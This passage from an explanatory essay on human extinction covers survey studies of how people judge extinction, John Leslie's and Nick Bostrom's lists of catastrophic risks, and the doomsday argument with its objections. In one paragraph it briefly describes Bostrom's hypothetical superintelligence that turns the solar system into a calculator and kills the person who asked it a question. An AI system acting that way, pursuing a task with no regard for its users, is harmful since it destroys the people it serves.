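The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. The first was the plain version, and the second was about zebras instead of people. The third resembled Schell's thought experiment, with catastrophes that sterilized 80% or 100% of people and killed nobody. The fourth reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. The fifth described a future better than today "in every conceivable way" unless humanity died out. The researchers then repeated the study with 855 Americans, and two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause to work on. The table gives the share who agreed with Parfit that the final step, to 100%, was bigger.

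| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people think the first step is bigger. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term, and the British results fit that explanation well. The American evidence is weaker, since the effect of the sterilization version there was not statistically significant. Even after the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans thought the first step was bigger. Some of them may have held something like the person-affecting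 view. The version with the very good future shows that many people will agree with Parfit if they are sure the future will be wonderful, but he never claimed that this was certain.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how much extinction matters relative to other problems, though they didn't repeat the three-outcome comparison. Between 66% and 70% of people in their American and Chinese samples said extinction within the next century would be bad. Yet when Americans ranked eight priorities for society, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

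Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the size of a loss by its probability, the reasoning that makes Sagan's total powerful. The training made no difference to how highly they prioritized preventing extinction. In another of their studies, the median American answer was that extinction would have to be 30% likely this century before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The same people's median estimate of the actual probability was 5%.

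## How likely is extinction? Leslie's survey and the doomsday argument

John Leslie also started with a 5% chance of extinction, though his figure covered the next five centuries. He later raised it to 30% or 40%, mainly because of the doomsday argument, which doesn't depend on any particular danger.

### A longer list of dangers

Schell and Sagan had written about nuclear war, and Parfit had used it as his example. The publisher of Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) advertised the book as the first comprehensive survey of possible catastrophes. In his review for Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell listed 23 of these catastrophes, including chemical warfare, annihilation by extraterrestrials and two entries called "something-we-know-not-what".

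Leslie described the main dangers in *The end is nigh* (1996), an article he published a month before the book. The table lists them beside Bostrom's eleven "bangs", the sudden extinctions in his 2002 paper. Bostrom ranked these roughly by how likely he thought they were, though he offered the ranking mainly to start a discussion.

| Danger | Leslie's worry | Place among Bostrom's bangs |
|---|---|---|
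| Nuclear war | Accidental war, and the spread of weapons to poor countries | 2nd |
| Biological weapons | Gene-spliced diseases, and vaccines that fail the attacker | 5th |
| Natural disease | A virus like AIDS that spreads by coughing | 9th |
| Nanotechnology | "Grey goo", tiny machines that keep copying themselves | 1st if deliberate, 6th if accidental |
| Computers | Breakdowns in vital systems, or the replacement of humanity | 4th, as badly programmed superintelligence |
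| Physics experiments | A particle accelerator that destroys the Earth or the galaxy | 8th |
| Comets and asteroids | An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs | 10th |
| Greenhouse warming | Warming that releases methane, which causes more warming | 11th |
| Ozone loss | Harm to plants, animals and ocean plankton | None; his example of an endurable risk |
| Pollution and lost habitats | Environmental collapse from many causes at once | None; a possible cause of a crunch |
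| Modified crops or microbes | "Green scum" that chokes out everything else | None |

All but one of Bostrom's bangs have counterparts on Leslie's list. The exception, which Bostrom ranked third, is that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. The overlap fits with Bostrom's recommendation of Leslie's first two chapters, but they ordered the dangers differently. Leslie thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away, whereas Bostrom put the malicious use of nanotechnology first.

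Leslie and Bostrom also feared different things from computers. Leslie worried that the computers controlling nuclear weapons might fail, and that people might let computers replace them. Some artificial intelligence researchers had told him that such a replacement would be good, since computers could be happier, cleverer and longer-lived than we are. Leslie doubted that computers would ever be conscious, and without consciousness they could not enjoy such lives. Bostrom imagined a mistake in which someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

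Leslie also considers disasters that physics experiments might cause. Space may be filled with a field that is trapped in its present state, like a ball in a hollow. A violent enough collision in an accelerator might knock the field out of that state, creating a bubble that would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy the galaxy. It is reassuring that cosmic rays already collide far more violently than particles in today's accelerators, but Leslie notes that some physicists expected to exceed even those energies within two centuries.

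Such a list is hard to turn into a single probability. Bracewell complained that Leslie refused to combine his separate risks on the grounds that the total can't exceed 100%. If the risks are independent, we can multiply the chances of surviving each one to get the chance of surviving them all. Ten risks of 3% each, for example, give a total risk of about 26%. Bracewell was right about the arithmetic, but it wouldn't have helped Leslie much. Leslie's estimates were guesses, and the dangers aren't independent, since a war could easily start an epidemic.

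### Why keep humanity going?

The fourth chapter of *The End of the World*, which Bostrom recommended, is called "Why Prolong Human History?" Leslie thought the answer had practical consequences. He counted some philosophical doctrines among the threats to our survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

Leslie argues against the idea that ethics is only a way of reducing conflict between whatever people happen to exist. He also argues against the claim, close to the person-affecting view, that people who never come to exist can't have had a right to be born. John Reilly, who reviewed the book in *The Long View* in 1998, adds that Leslie attacks the political philosopher John Rawls. Leslie thinks Rawls's theory of justice as fairness gives us no reason to prefer a large population to a small one, or even to none. He also opposes those who think an empty world would be better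 because any population will include some unhappy people. His own ethics, which Reilly describes as utilitarian, gives humanity a reason to continue, because lives worth living are good and extinction would prevent a great many of them.

Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon?*, sympathized with the book's main argument but complained that Leslie had neglected the Repugnant Conclusion. The omission matters because Leslie's case rests on utilitarianism, which Parfit distrusted for leading to that conclusion.

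Leslie thinks humanity's survival may require a deliberate choice about more than weapons. His list of dangers includes "unwillingness to rear children", and Reilly reports his claim that humanity would die out by 2400 if everyone had Germany's birth rate. That date looks too early. If each generation were 60% as large as the one before, roughly what Germany's birth rate implied at the time, several million people would still be alive in 2400.

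### The doomsday argument

The cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but didn't publish it. Bostrom writes in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, that Leslie heard rumors of it from the physicist Frank Tipler and in 1989 was the first to set it out clearly in print.

Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, introduces the argument with two urns. One contains ten numbered balls and the other a million, but you don't know which is which. You draw a ball at random from one of them, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten from the ten-ball urn and one in a million from the million-ball urn, so you almost certainly drew from the ten-ball urn.

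Carter and Leslie treat your place in history like the number on the ball. You start by estimating the probability of early extinction from ordinary evidence, such as the number of nuclear weapons. Next you work out your birth rank, your position in the sequence of all human births, which is around 60 billion. You then assume that you are equally likely to be any of the people who will ever live. Bostrom calls this the self-sampling assumption. If N people will ever live, your chance of having any particular rank is 1/N, so your actual rank is more probable if humanity ends soon. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

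new odds of early extinction = old odds × (total births if humanity lasts ÷ total births if it ends soon)

Suppose the total will be 100 billion births if humanity ends soon and 100 trillion if it lasts. If the ordinary evidence makes an early end 1% likely, the odds are 1 to 99. The larger total is 1,000 times the smaller, so the argument raises the odds to 1,000 to 99, or about 91%. A starting probability of 5% would rise to 98%.

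Any rank below 100 billion has the same effect here. If you had been the 150 billionth person, you would have known that humanity had not ended early. Since a high rank would have ruled out an early end, a low rank must count in favor of one.

The doomsday argument multiplies the odds of early extinction that you start with, so it can't show by itself that the end is near. Someone who starts at one in a million ends up at only one in a thousand. Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, uses the example of gremlins bowling in his attic to illustrate that a hypothesis can explain the evidence perfectly, in this case the noises he hears up there, and still be very improbable.

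The physicist Richard Gott, who independently discovered a version of the argument, left out this starting estimate. He predicted with 95% confidence that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more people would be born, using only the number born so far. Bostrom objects that we know other relevant things. If you were going to blow up Stonehenge tonight, you wouldn't estimate how long it will last from its age alone.

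If the argument is sound, it also undermines the huge totals that make extinction seem so bad. In the example, a 9% chance of 100 trillion births gives an expected total of about nine trillion from the long future. The argument makes larger futures less likely, so if that future were a hundred times larger, its probability would fall to about 0.1%, and the expected total would still be only about ten trillion.

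### Leslie's own numbers

In the book, Leslie calls humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". In his February 1996 article, the risk of extinction over the same period rises from about 5% to 40%, not to 98%. The book and the article were published a month apart, so the difference between their estimates probably reflects how rough his guess was.

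Leslie told Smith (1998, *John Leslie, The End Of The World*) that his estimate in the book was 5% before the doomsday argument and 30% after it, and that it was no higher because the universe may well be indeterministic. An urn already contains a definite number of balls when you draw from it, but if the future depends partly on chance events that haven't happened yet, there may not yet be a fact about how many people will ever live. Leslie thought this weakened the argument without destroying it. In effect, he multiplied the odds of extinction by about 8 in the book and 13 in the article, instead of 1,000. The formula doesn't determine how large this reduction should be, so Leslie's final figures depend on his judgment of both the dangers and the reduction.

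A 30% risk spread evenly over five centuries is about 7% per century, which isn't far from some recent estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, and that AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, though his figure covers all existential catastrophes, including curtailment. These estimates don't show that the doomsday argument is right, since people can reach such numbers by considering particular dangers.

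### Objections and replies

A Roman could have used the doomsday argument to predict that humanity would end long before now. According to Reilly, Leslie answers that the Roman was early in human history, which was an unlikely position to be in. Any method based on probability misleads a few people. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they aren't among the first tenth of humanity, 90% of them will be right.

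Mark Greenberg made a deeper objection in the London Review of Books in 1999, calling the argument a case study in "probabilistic illusion". He argued that you can infer how many balls an urn holds from the one drawn only if it was drawn at random and was certain to be in the urn even if there were only a few. In his view, people can't meet both conditions. If you could have been born anywhere in a history of trillions of people, you might well not have existed in a shorter one. But if the first 100 billion people would be the same whatever happened later, you were always going to be among them, and you can't infer what comes next from your birth rank.

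Leslie replied that only the actual course of history matters, and that a vast future would still make you exceptionally early. Greenberg said this begged the question by assuming that a vast future is unlikely. Bostrom gives a better reply in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument* (2001). He says the argument concerns what it is reasonable to believe, not the physical chance of being born at a certain time. Suppose amnesia has made you forget when you were born, and a reliable person tells you that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. If you then learn that you were the 60 billionth, you should lean toward the smaller total.

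This is persuasive if you considered the two totals equally likely before you learned your rank, but perhaps you shouldn't have. According to the self-indication assumption, your existence is itself evidence that many people exist, because a larger population includes more people you could have been. In the earlier example, this would raise the odds in favor of the long future from 99:1 to 99,000:1. Learning your low birth rank would then divide those odds by 1,000, returning the probability of early extinction to 1%. Bostrom, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, traces this objection to a 1992 article by Dennis Dieks.

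Leslie replied that merely possible people don't find themselves anywhere. Suppose God tosses a coin once, creating ten people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails. Leslie thought that anyone created this way should consider heads and tails equally likely, since she couldn't have found herself not existing. Schell had made a similar point about the unborn.

In 1996 Bostrom challenged this reply with a thought experiment. Three buildings have 100 sleepers each, one per floor, and a fourth has three, on its lowest floors. An experimenter picks a building at random and wakes everyone in it. You wake on the second floor. The doomsday argument puts the probability that you are in a full building at 8%. But if the experimenter keeps repeating this, 75% of the people who wake on the second floor will be in full buildings, and anyone who bets at odds based on the 8% figure will lose money.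 Leslie accepted this for repeated experiments but not for a single one, and human history happens only once.

Bostrom later rejected the self-indication assumption too. He imagines physicists with two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more likely. Settling physics this way does seem absurd. But overriding everything we know about nuclear war and disease by counting births is also strange, so this example is a weak defense of the doomsday argument.

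Another problem is how to define the reference class, the group from which you are supposed to be a random draw. It might include only *Homo sapiens*, or also our distant ancestors and whatever our descendants become. Leslie answered that we can draw the line more or less where we like, provided the conclusion is about the same group. This makes the conclusion less frightening, since a group that excludes our much-altered descendants could end because people had changed, without anyone dying early.

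In 2002, Bostrom judged that the doomsday argument may be sound in theory, but that our case doesn't meet some of the conditions for applying it. He thinks its conclusion depends on very strong assumptions about the reference class. He therefore couldn't use it to support his own estimate that the probability of existential disaster is at least 25%.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, are more favorable. They keep the factor of 1/N and argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. We can run the argument for *Homo sapiens* and again for the whole genus *Homo*, and each version applies to the total for its own group. They even accept that the last survivor of a catastrophe should take her position as some evidence that few people lived before her, though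 her knowledge of history would count for much more. They describe the 1/N factor as modest, which is fair if we have strong evidence about the future, as the survivor has about the past. But we don't have such evidence, and in the example above the same factor turned 1% into 91%.

### A time of perils

In 1994 Sagan called the present "the time of perils". For the first time, a species on Earth can destroy itself, but can also protect itself by spreading to other planets. Leslie wrote in 1998 that the next century and a half would be "a period of grave danger", and that humanity would have an excellent chance of surviving many more millennia if it got through. Parfit later agreed.

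The large numbers in the case against extinction depend on the risk falling a great deal and staying low. If it stayed at 7% per century, humanity would have less than one chance in a thousand of lasting another 10,000 years, let alone the ten million in Sagan's calculation.

But the idea leads to another version of the doomsday argument, which the philosopher Andreas Mogensen presents in *Doomsday rings twice*. If we live in the time of perils and humanity survives it, we are among the most important people who will ever live, because so many later lives depend on us. It would be surprising to be in such a tiny group, and our position is much less unusual if humanity dies out soon. With the same starting probability of 5% and the same ratio of 1,000, the probability of early extinction again rises to about 98%. Mogensen rejects the original doomsday argument but thinks the objection from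 self-indication does not defeat this one. He suggests that we can avoid its conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect humanity's long-run future.
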